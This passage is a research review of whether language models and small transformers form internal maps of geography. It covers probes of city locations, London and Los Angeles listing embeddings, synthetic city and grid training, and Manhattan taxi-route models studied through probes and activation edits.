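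How strongly their data support the forecast depends on how one measures improvement. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, R² rose by 64 percent for New York and by 3 percent for the world, but the world score had little room to rise. The variance left unexplained by the probe fell least for New York, by 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for the world and 32 percent for the United States.

No published study appears to have repeated the New York test on a newer or larger model. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so its low scores are weak evidence about what current models contain. Later studies of single cities have used newer models, but they give the models descriptions or coordinates instead of bare names.

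### Descriptions of places in London

A bare name such as "Borden Avenue Bridge" contains little information about location, so apart from clues in the spelling, an accurate prediction has to rely on what the model learned in training. A host's description of a flat, however, might mention that Venice Beach is a mile away. A probe could then succeed even if the model hasn't learned where Venice Beach is, because the activation preserves the words and the probe can learn the location from other listings that mention them. The natural baseline for descriptions is therefore a predictor that uses only the words.

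Shingleton, Bıçakçı and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Spatio-Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied descriptions of Airbnb properties in London. They report that vectors from existing models had spatial structure without any geographic training. Training a small extra component, a "geo-adapter", made this structure much sharper. With it, they could approximately locate properties even after removing explicit geographic references from the text.

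Removing those references rules out the simplest explanation, that the vectors only preserve place names. But other words can still indicate an area. For example, flats near the financial district are probably described differently from flats near a large park. The adapter's success shows that the vectors contain usable clues, but because it was trained on London locations, it could have learned the link between clues and positions from that training.

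In *A graph-based community detection approach for identifying the semantic neighbourhoods* (2026), the same researchers mapped 40,346 London property listings. They ran each listing through E5-Mistral-7B, a language model adapted to turn a text into one vector, and took the final layer's vector at the last token. They then used K-means, which groups similar vectors, to sort the listings into 61 clusters, and coloured each property on a map by its cluster. The clusters showed substantial spatial structure, even though the clustering used no coordinates.

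Shingleton and colleagues made a second map by linking each listing to the 10 nearest listings on the ground and to the 6 with the most similar vectors. Neighbourhoods are more compact on this map, but it is not evidence about the model because the real layout of London was part of the input.

They also compared both sets of groups with a census-based classification of London's areas, using a score that is 0 for no association and 1 for perfect agreement. The text-only groups scored 0.143, lower than London's 33 boroughs at 0.177. To test for detail within each borough, they combined the text-only groups with the boroughs, which scored 0.189, compared with 0.148 for shuffled labels. This suggests some structure within boroughs. But the shuffled figure appears to come from the neighbourhoods on the second map. Chance agreement can be higher for more scattered groups, so the difference may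 overstate the text's contribution.

The text was more informative about amenities. On a graph built from distance alone, 78 percent of the neighbourhoods had more places to eat and drink near their centre than at their edge. Adding the text vectors raised this to 90 percent. Shingleton and colleagues caution that hosts write for visitors, so the result maps the "short-term rental city" rather than London as its residents know it.

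### Coordinates in London and Los Angeles

Chu and colleagues reversed the test by giving models a location and asking for a description. They used another language model to extract short phrases about location, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings. This produced 226,250 pairs of locations and phrases for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London.

Without further training, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B did poorly. Chu and colleagues scored how similar the generated phrases were in meaning to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Phrases drawn at random from the training data scored 0.441 for Los Angeles and 0.466 for London. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored between 0.405 and 0.456, below random phrases in both cities. Gemma-4-12B scored 0.439 for Los Angeles, just below random phrases, and 0.501 for London, above them.

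Chu and colleagues infer that the models had limited knowledge of the two cities, but the test could hide such knowledge. The random phrases came from real listings and so had the right style, which an untrained model has to guess. The instructions also told the model to use only the information in the location it received, which could discourage it from recalling anything else about the area. A model might also know a great deal about Santa Monica but be unable to recognise it from a latitude and longitude with six decimal places.

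The researchers then trained small sets of added weights, leaving the original models unchanged. They compared several ways of supplying the location, including coordinates as text and a continuous vector of 144 numbers. A fixed formula computes this vector from the coordinates, and a trained layer converts it into an input that the language model can take in place of a word. Nearby locations get similar vectors even when their coordinates, written as text, differ in several tokens.

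At locations in the training data, coordinates as text worked best overall. An exact coordinate acts as a unique label, which helps a model memorise the matching phrase. The ranking changed in areas that Chu and colleagues left out of training. The table shows similarity in meaning for those areas. Copying phrases from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 for Los Angeles and 0.531 for London.

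| Model | Los Angeles, text | Los Angeles, vector | London, text | London, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.533 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.535 | 0.543 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

The vector did better in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small, and Chu and colleagues trained each of these models only once. The missing areas were small squares, about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre wide in London. The models had to fill short gaps between familiar streets, which is much easier than placing a missing borough.

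### What the training added

Chu and colleagues compared activations before and after training. They gave each model a description, asked for the coordinates, and read the activations just before the answer. They then trained small neural networks to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at five layers. The networks' error was lower for all the trained models than for the original ones, and in most cases it fell towards the later layers.

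These probes show that training added location information, but not that it added a general map. The probes were tested on a random subset of descriptions from the models' training data, so a trained model could have memorised where a test description belongs. The original models didn't have this advantage, but without a baseline that uses only the words, their scores can't show how much information they held about either city.

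Chu and colleagues point out that in many cases the vector models did as well as or better than the models trained on text coordinates, even though the text models' training data included the exact numbers next to each description. They take this as a sign that the vector encourages spatial organisation. But the vector is computed from the same coordinates, so both kinds of model received the location of every training description.

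The cluster maps test for spatial organisation without a trained probe. The researchers fed each model a regular grid of locations covering the city, recorded the activation where the description would begin, and sorted the activations into 10 groups. Maps from the original models showed only faint horizontal and vertical bands, which probably reflect the digits of the coordinates. Maps from the models trained with the vector showed large connected regions.

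The clustering step didn't use coordinates, but each activation was computed from one, and a smooth input can produce connected regions by itself. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by clustering the location vectors alone, which divided each city into regular blocks. The trained models, however, grouped the coast around Santa Monica with the coast around Long Beach, although the two are far apart. That grouping must come from the descriptions. It also makes the activations a less accurate map of distance, because it puts similar places together even when they aren't close.

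A small test of the models' answers shows a similar change. Chu and colleagues had versions of Gemma complete a sentence giving the distance to Los Angeles International Airport from seven locations 1.3 to 21.3 miles away. The original model's answers had almost no correlation with the true distances (−0.04). After training with the vector, the correlation was about 0.90. But a version trained on arbitrary grid labels had a smaller average error, 4.7 miles compared with 5.6, because it answered about 12 miles nearly every time. With seven locations, these figures are imprecise.

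### Streets, stations and districts

Most evidence at a finer scale comes from models' written answers. *GPT4GEO* (2023) asked GPT-4 for the coordinates of stations on Hong Kong's metro. The model left out 30 to 40 percent of a line's stations unless the researchers first asked it to list them in order. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini-3.8-flash, to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. Such answers can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model could produce them from memorised lists without representing the layout of the places in its activations.

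*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained language models on local descriptions and routes, then examined their activations. A linear probe could recover the coordinates of individual places, and a nonlinear one was more accurate. A linear probe that predicted the distance between two places from both their activations had an R² of only 0.20. The probe could score low on that test even if the activations encoded a perfect map, because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. Moving a place east brings it closer to some places and takes it further from others.

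There seems to be almost no work on how streets, postcodes and transit networks are represented in the activations of models trained only on general text. Gurnee and Tegmark included New York's transit stops in their list of places, but they averaged their results across all types of place. Beckmann and colleagues found connections between streets inside a model, but that model had learned about Manhattan from taxi routes.

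## Models trained from scratch on a known layout

Researchers who find a map in Llama-2 can't tell what produced it. The training text included coordinates, addresses, travel times and news reports, and few people could afford to remove one of these and train the model again. A small model is easy to retrain, and researchers decide where the places are, which facts about them the model learns and how often each place comes up. They can change one of these and see whether the map changes.

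### Seven tasks on the same cities

Park took the positions of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and gave each city a random code, such as c_4879, that contains no clue to its location. The positions lie on a flat chart with ten units to a degree. The model never receives them. It receives only questions and answers calculated from them, such as

dist(c_865,c_4879)=769

which means that the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the chart. There are seven kinds of question. The last column of the table is plain geometry rather than one of Park's results. It lists what someone could do to the whole map without altering any answer, apart from sliding it sideways, which never matters.

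| Task | Question | Changes that alter no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Turning, mirroring |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Turning, mirroring |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Turning, mirroring, resizing |
| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Turning, mirroring, stretching one way while squeezing the other |
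| Compass | In which of eight directions is one city from another? | Resizing |
| Inside | Is one city within the outline of several others? | Turning, mirroring, resizing, stretching |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | Turning, mirroring, resizing, stretching |

All the distances together determine the map except for which way it faces. The angles also leave its size undetermined, so one might expect a model trained on distances to have the better map.

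Park trained a separate six-layer transformer from random weights on each task, and the result was the opposite. In PCA plots, distance training arranged the cities in long threads, while angle training arranged them on a two-dimensional sheet. Compass training produced fragments, and the "inside" task produced a diffuse cloud. These patterns were fairly consistent across three random starts. Perimeter training also often produced a sheet, even though a perimeter is only a sum of distances, so the shape of the activations depends on more than how much information the answers contain about the layout.

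Linear probes could recover the coordinates from nearly all of these models, eventually reaching an R² close to 1 for every task except crossing, which the model failed to learn on its own. The threads left by distance training therefore contain the coordinates, but not in the directions along which the activations vary most. The arrangement was essentially fixed after the first 15 percent of training, while the answers kept improving.

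### Several tasks at once

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. One reason it gives is that as a network has to perform more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Park's cities allow a direct test of the hypothesis, since two models can learn about the same world from entirely different questions.

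Park measured the similarity between models with CKA. It was as low as 0.48 between models trained on single tasks, even with the crossing task excluded, but always above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks each. It averaged about 0.85 in the later layers even when the two models had no task in common. Chance can't explain these values, because each of the roughly 4,500 cities was represented by only 256 numbers, which should keep the chance level of CKA below 0.1. However, the values measure how similar the models are to each other, not how closely they match the true map.

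The evidence for a map is the PCA plot of a model trained on all seven tasks, which looks like a map of the world and is almost as clear as the one a probe produces. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, an abstract about the same setup, the linear map exists in all the models, and training on more tasks enlarges it until it dominates the leading components. In the four-town example, multiplying the coordinates by 20 would raise their share of the variance from 2 to 89 percent, although a probe could already read them perfectly at the original size.

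The reason more tasks enlarge the map is still unknown. Part of the effect could come from the amount of distinct data. Every model trained on 42 million rows in total, but this was 42 passes over one million distinct rows for a single-task model and six passes over seven million for the seven-task model. Training one model on seven million different angle questions would help to separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more distinct examples.

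The seven-task model also learned crossing, as did every model trained on crossing together with another task. Park suggests that the model learns an arrangement of cities from the other task, which it can then use for crossing.

Some of the structure comes from the names, even in this artificial world. Cities whose codes begin with zero formed separate clusters, probably because answers never start with a zero and the model learned to treat that digit differently. Park excluded those cities from the analysis.

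### Adding cities to a finished map

A person with a map of the Atlantic could mark a new island on it from a few bearings and then estimate its distance from Lisbon. Park tested whether the seven-task model could do the same with 100 invented cities, collectively called Atlantis, scattered around 35°N, 35°W. Adding these cities doesn't change the correct answer to any question about the existing ones.

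Park continued the model's training on 100,000 questions of one kind, each involving at least one Atlantis city, mixed with some of the original data. Park then tested the model on all seven kinds of question about Atlantis. Training on angle questions improved it on all seven, but after training on distance questions it could answer distance questions about Atlantis and was no better at the other six kinds.

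Adding a second task didn't solve the problem. Models trained on distance and another task often did worse than models trained on only the better of the two, so distance training interfered with what the models would have learned from the other task.

To find where the model represented the new cities, Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to those in Atlantis. This resembles the tests that hold out a country, except that the model itself had learned about the missing region only recently. The probe put the Atlantis cities roughly in the right place when the extra training left out distance, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was included. In a model that had Atlantis in its training data from the start, the Atlantis cities were located as accurately as any others, so the empty ocean around them didn't cause the errors.

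Park hypothesizes that distance training stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use and that neither PCA nor the probe detects. The tasks that helped each other most with Atlantis tended to be those whose single-task models had similar activations, and models trained only on distance had activations unlike the others. This correlation supports the hypothesis, but Park hasn't identified the mechanism. The problem persisted in a model with about four times as many parameters, which makes a lack of capacity a less likely cause.

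In the Atlantis experiment, the model had a prominent map and gave correct distances for the new cities, but it represented those cities away from the map. Answering questions about a new place correctly therefore doesn't establish that a model has added the place to its map, even when the map is clear.

### A simulated town

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues used a similar design but started with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They continued its training on descriptions of an invented town, a square 100 kilometres across with 1,024 places. Each place name is a new token, so the model had no prior knowledge of it. The extra training destroyed the model's general language ability.

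Each description gives the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. After training on 80 percent of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11 percent, and bearings with an error of 0.79 percent. After training on 40 percent, the errors were 2.63 percent for distances and 5.36 percent for bearings.

This shows that the model did more than memorise pairs, but the test is easier than the word "local" suggests. Each description is local in that it covers only two places, but Xia and colleagues mention no limit on how far apart those places can be. One distance and one bearing fix a place relative to another, so 1,023 well-chosen descriptions would determine the layout of the whole town. If the data cover every pair, 40 percent of the descriptions is about 200 times that number.

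They trained a small neural network to predict coordinates from the model's activations, using 90 percent of the places. On the other 10 percent, its average error was 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 when the activations came from the original Qwen model and about 38 for always guessing the centre of the town. A linear probe had an error of 5 kilometres, so most of the layout could be read out linearly. They also took places three at a time and compared the distances and angles between their activations with those on the ground. The correlations were high, which suggests that the activations preserve distances as well as containing the coordinates.

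The model could also use the layout to answer a new kind of question. After further training on whether a place lies inside a given circle or triangle, it was right about 97 percent of the time for places that had never appeared in such questions. Unlike Atlantis, these places were already part of the model's layout before the further training began.

### Better answers from a worse map

Xia and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers alone. Only the answer tokens counted towards the training error, so the model never had to predict a place name. Its answers were even more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.003 percent. But the probe's error rose from 1.2 to 23 kilometres, and distances in the activations matched distances on the ground poorly.

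They conclude that a well-organised layout of individual places isn't strictly necessary for predicting relations between them. This is probably right for the activations they examined, but they read only the final hidden state of each name. The model could have formed a clear map in an earlier layer, or at the point where it generates the answer.

A version trained only on shortest paths through the town, without distances or bearings between places, had a less accurate map, with a probe error of 11 kilometres. A model trained on both descriptions and routes found the exact shortest path for 84 percent of new pairs of places. When the researchers made it take a wrong road partway, however, it chose a usable road at the next step only 12 percent of the time. A model can therefore have a quite accurate representation of where places are and a poor one of which roads connect them.

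### Walking around a grid

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models on a four-by-four grid. One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps, written as square names with directions between them, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Others learned to give the shortest path between two squares after reading a walk. All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture with a new tokenizer, which suggests they started from random weights.

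The names of the squares change with every walk, so the model can store the general form of a grid in its weights but has to work out from the text which name belongs where. This setup resembles the hidden grids that Lepori and colleagues put in their prompts, except that the model here was trained only on such walks.

In the random-walk model, a linear probe for a square's coordinates had an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8. By layer 7, the top two principal components lined up with the grid's two axes. This alignment is stronger evidence of a grid layout than the probe score. With only 16 positions, a probe could recover the coordinates even if the model gave each position an unrelated label, but such labels would not form a grid in a PCA plot.

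Baumgartner and colleagues also report that the probe's directions for x and y were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, and describe the representation as a genuine Cartesian coordinate system. The cosine adds little support for that description, because activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

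They then set the activations of all the earlier direction words to zero at a chosen layer and asked the model to complete a loop of four to twelve steps. Its accuracy was close to zero when they did this in early layers, but 100 percent from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model had evidently moved the information from the direction words into other activations. The experiment doesn't show that the information had moved into the x and y directions specifically, because the researchers didn't alter those.

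The map didn't last to the end of the network. In layers 11 and 12, squares were grouped by the moves available from them, so each corner formed its own cluster and the four central squares merged into one. This makes sense because the model is about to output a legal move. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a similar result in transformers trained from scratch on other walks, whose final activations closely matched the shape of the correct next-step predictions. Looking only at the last layer could therefore miss a map that exists in the middle layers.

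The shortest-path models had no such clear map. One of them, trained on walks that visit every square exactly once, gave nearly the same activation to squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. It performed its own task perfectly but found only 3.6 percent of the paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the opposite edge. The random-walk model predicted steps on the larger grid with 98.3 percent accuracy.

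Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model learned from exploring or from pursuing a goal. Another possible explanation, which also fits the results from the simulated town, is what the models were trained to predict. The random-walk model had to predict every part of the walk, while the shortest-path models were scored only on the path they produced. In both studies, the models with the poorer maps were not trained to predict the text that introduced the places. Training a shortest-path model to predict both its walks and the path would show how much this matters.

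The training objective can change the geometry even when the data stay the same. In *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images rather than text. The networks learned to predict an internal summary of the next view from the current view and an action. A smooth route through a maze became jagged in the activations under one common objective but stayed smooth under another, where distances between activations also tracked progress towards the goal. However, the networks with smoother routes sometimes lost information about objects that the others kept, such as a block to be pushed. A version designed to keep this information also learned a map of streets from first-person videos of city walks.

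### When neighbours are enough

In many of these experiments, the model receives facts about places far apart, or it can add up steps and directions. It is less clear why a model would form a map if it learns only which places are adjacent, since it could memorise each pair separately.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that such models form a global layout even when trained only on the links of small networks of points. Once the models had been trained to memorise every link, points far apart in the network were also far apart in the activations. The layout took longer to form than the links took to memorise, and it followed the network's leading eigenvectors, which are the counterpart of the slow waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for word embeddings.

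But *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) finds that this depends on how the points are linked. Models trained on a simple chain of 60 points memorised the links perfectly but formed no coherent global layout. Models trained on a ring with a few random shortcuts kept neighbours together almost perfectly. One possible reason is that neighbours on such a ring share other neighbours, while no two points in a chain with one-way links lead to the same next point. Street networks and descriptions of regions contain many shared neighbours, so real geography probably resembles the ring more than the chain.

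### How far this applies to ordinary text

Park's experiment shows that a map can form without the word associations that explain much of the geography in word embeddings. Each question used randomly chosen cities, so the codes for nearby cities were no more likely to appear together than those for distant ones, and the information about the layout was in the answers. Ordinary text contains both kinds of evidence, and a model such as Llama-2 could have built its map from either.

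The results also help explain why PCA plots of language models seldom look like maps. All of Park's tasks depend only on position, so the seven-task model doesn't need to represent anything else about a city. Predicting ordinary text also requires information about a place's language, size, history and type. Training on more varied text could enlarge those features as much as it enlarges the map, and in Llama-2 the leading components do separate types of place.

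The Atlantis result is less certain to apply to large models. Judging by its dimensions, Park's main model has roughly 1.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Llama-2-7B. Training data would also present new facts about a real town in many forms, rather than as 100,000 questions of one kind. To test this, researchers could invent a town, teach a large model its distances from known cities, and check whether an existing probe puts the town in the right place.

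Coverage differs too. Each of Park's cities appears about 400 times in a million distance questions, while ordinary text mentions Paris far more often than a town in Siberia. Park's answers are also exact and never contradict each other. A model that learns from people's descriptions must learn from vague, uneven and sometimes false statements, and none of these experiments measures how much of this a model can tolerate and still form a map. Beckmann and colleagues studied a model trained on routes through Manhattan. The street plan is real, but the routes have none of the vagueness of ordinary writing.

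## Manhattan street by street in a model trained on taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues found almost every intersection and most of the streets in the activations of one of these models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 conclusion is based mainly on the routes that the models produced rather than on their activations.

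### Learning a city from turns

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides from early 2014. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, with a two-way street counting as two links. Each link has one of eight compass directions. A training example lists, in order, the starting intersection, the destination, the moves between them (such as "N NW NE") and an end marker. It contains no coordinates and doesn't name the intersections along the way.

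The researchers built three training sets. The first has the shortest path for each taxi ride, about 2.9 million routes. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after adding random delays to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks, which take a random legal move at each step. The model trained on the first set has 89 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

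All three models seemed to do very well. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were valid, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every move a model ranked first was legal. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Their example is Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, with play continuing until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full. Many Manhattan intersections also allow the same moves as one another, so a model can often choose a legal move without representing exactly where the taxi is.

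They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair passes only if the model gives every move in all 30 a probability above 1 percent after the second route.

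The distinction test uses two routes that end at different intersections or have different destinations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that the model makes. A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
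|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model is nearly perfect at distinction but fails compression half the time. Compression is a strict test, though. If each continuation has 80 moves, one pair involves 2,400 checks. Failing about one check in 3,500 would then be enough to fail half the pairs, assuming failures are independent.

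The scores also depend on the 1 percent threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to one in 10,000, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. At one in a million, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

### Drawing a map from the outputs

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the models' routes. For each model, they sampled 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its true place and follows each route move by move, drawing the real street whenever a move is legal. If a move is illegal, it draws a new street labeled with that direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection makes the largest number of the following moves legal.

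In the main version, an intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, with no two in the same direction, and no street can span more than half a mile. If the algorithm can't fit a route within these limits, it leaves the route unfinished, which happened with 1,987 of the random-walk model's routes.

The resulting map contained impossible streets. Some were labeled "north-west" but led east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed the direction of one move in some of them, to match the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that occasional wrong moves could not fully explain the impossible streets in the model's map.

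However, the algorithm treats every illegal move as a false street, and a model with an accurate map could also make illegal moves if it lost track of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at 10th Street but the activations represent an intersection at 14th Street. The model may then produce a series of moves that are legal from 14th Street but not from 10th, and the algorithm has to draw a false street to fit them. The control changes a single direction, which is often easier to repair because the rest of the route still follows from the taxi's true position. The control therefore makes isolated slips an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have lost track of the taxi.

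The models also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the shortest-path model's moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. At 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 97 percent of routes valid when half the moves were random. With three-quarters of the moves replaced, 74 percent were valid. That share fell to 51 percent when each replacement was the legal move the model ranked lowest instead of a random one.

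In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that some of these failures reflect poor planning rather than an inaccurate map. Random walks rarely follow the shortest path, so a model trained on them may not learn to reach a distant goal within 100 moves. They therefore tested only pairs of intersections up to 50 moves apart. They also used smaller models and trained them for six passes through the same random walks instead of one.

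One of their models was also trained to predict its own next activation from the current activation and the next move. The map reconstructed from its routes had only scattered false streets, most of them local. The extra objective probably helped, since the other models' maps had more errors. Shorter distances and longer training may also have made the map cleaner than the original one.

### Finding the intersections and streets

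Beckmann and colleagues studied the large random-walk model from Vafa and colleagues. To get a direction representing each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. They identified the taxi's position in new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation.

Decoding the taxi's position worked best at layer 18, where 99.6 percent of the 4,497 intersections in the new rides were decoded with at least 90 percent accuracy. The result confirms that the taxi's position is readable, but decoding could be just as accurate if the model stored the intersections as 4,497 unrelated labels, so it doesn't show that the model represents how they are arranged.

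To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers edited the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just west of its goal, and another intersection, T, is just south of the goal. The correct move is east from X but north from T. At layer 11, they changed the activation h to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. The "teleportation" succeeds if the model's top choice is now the move that leads from T to the goal.

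The edit succeeded in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 percent of the 4,202 testable intersections, and at least once for 99.3 percent. In a sample of 200 scenes, the model chose the right move for T 93 percent of the time after the edit, never without it, and 8 percent of the time after an edit with random intersections. The model therefore uses its representation of the current intersection to choose a move. But every scene is one move from the goal, so the test doesn't show that the model uses a layout of the whole city.

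The directions also contain information about the streets. Beckmann and colleagues applied the model's final output step to each intersection's average activation at layer 31 and counted a move as legal if its probability was above 1 percent. This gave the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections, compared with 9.6 percent for always guessing the most common set.

To test whether the model represents where a move leads, and not only whether the move is possible, the researchers trained eight linear probes, one for each direction of travel. Each probe takes an activation from an ordinary ride and predicts the direction in activation space that represents the next intersection. They trained the probes on rides through three-quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest.

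The probes picked the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates for 89.2 percent of legal moves, including moves that the taxi didn't make. With shuffled targets, they were right 0.03 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a street map than decoding single intersections, because if the model stored intersections as unrelated labels, a probe couldn't work out the neighbours of an intersection left out of its training.

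A probe can't show that the model uses these links, so Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets. They consider this test less reliable than the probes. As a smaller model trained, the rate at which the correct intersection ranked in the top five fell from 59 to 32 percent, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72 to 83 percent. They suspect the test becomes less suitable during training because it supplies only one past position, while the model normally uses several.

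### Whether the layout is a sheet

A model's street map can be accurate even if it doesn't lie on a flat plane in activation space. Similarly, a subway diagram shows which stations are connected but distorts the distances between them.

A linear probe can predict the intersections' coordinates from their directions with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 in an untrained network. The untrained network probably scores this high because rides through neighbouring intersections often share starting points and destinations, which makes their average activations similar even with random weights. This overlap could also explain some of the trained model's geographic order.

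A flat map of Manhattan can be read from the activations, but the coordinates account for only a small part of how the directions vary. At layer 18, 90 percent of the variance of the 4,516 directions is spread over 244 dimensions. The estimate of dimension based on PCA eigenvalues is 101, compared with 2 for a flat sheet with equal variance along both axes, so no two dimensions together can hold more than √(2/101), or 14 percent, of the variance.

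The directions are grouped mainly by legal moves. Two intersections several kilometres apart can have similar directions if a taxi can leave both only to the north-east or south-east. This counts against a smooth curved sheet, on which neighbours should also be neighbours on the ground. The number of dimensions doesn't rule out such a sheet, because the fast waves in Karkada and colleagues' theory can bend a sheet through many dimensions.

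There are 104 sets of legal moves. For 91 percent of intersections, the direction is closer to the average direction for its own set than to the average for any other set. Beckmann and colleagues also sorted the directions into 104 clusters and compared the clusters with the sets of legal moves and with 104 geographic clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.574 with the sets of legal moves and 0.192 with the geographic clusters.

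Location still has some effect among intersections with the same legal moves. The average cosine similarity between pairs of them was 0.290 for the closest fifth of pairs on the ground and 0.213 for the furthest fifth. The arrangement resembles the four-town example, with the set of legal moves in place of the country. A probe can recover the coordinates, but distances between activations are a poor guide to distances on the ground.

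This grouping makes sense for a model trained to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues tracked how it developed during the training of a smaller random-walk model. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, they could decode the exact set of legal moves from the model's activations for 87 percent of intersections, but could reliably identify the intersection itself for only 9 percent. By step 30,000, they could identify more than 95 percent. The model seems to have first grouped intersections by their legal moves and then separated those within each group.

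The teleportation edit doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates, because swapping one intersection's activation direction for another's would work even if the directions had no geographic order.

### A compass that points to the goal

The model also has to choose among the legal moves at each intersection. Beckmann and colleagues found that it does this with what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination.

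They sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the goal. They first subtracted each intersection's own average, so that the groups would reflect the bearing more than the taxi's location. If μ_b is the average activation for group b and θ_b is the bearing at its centre, the two axes of the compass are

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

An activation's angle in the plane of these axes gives the bearing of the goal. On new rides, the median error was 18.1 degrees at layer 16, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

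The model's routes depend on the compass. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing for 12 moves, the taxi travelled in that direction with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent, but more than 99 percent of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane instead made almost no difference.

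The model uses some spatial information, because a bearing depends on the goal's position relative to the taxi. The model could calculate the bearing by subtracting the taxi's coordinates from the goal's, but these experiments don't establish how it does so.

Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The model learned from random walks, so its routes are usually much longer than they need to be. Shifting the activations along this direction cut the average length of successful routes from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest path, but slightly fewer routes reached the destination.

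### How overlapping directions cause wrong turns

The model tracks the taxi by building on its earlier positions rather than recalculating the whole route. When Beckmann and colleagues removed information about past positions from rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they kept only the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7 percent.

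Errors arise because thousands of directions share a few hundred dimensions and so overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its closest neighbour's is 48.1 degrees (a cosine of 0.67). If the activation has a strength of 400 along the direction for the taxi's true intersection, it also has a strength of about 267 along the neighbour's. Interference has to overcome this gap of 133 for the neighbour to become the stronger of the two. If the true signal weakens to 170, the gap shrinks to 56.

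Mistaking one intersection for another is often harmless. If the wrong intersection has the same legal moves as the right one, the model's next move will still be legal, and the earlier positions can then correct the error. An illegal move becomes likely when the signal for the correct intersection is so weak that a less similar one is stronger. Even if the correct intersection stays strongest, several weaker wrong ones can together make the model favour an illegal move.

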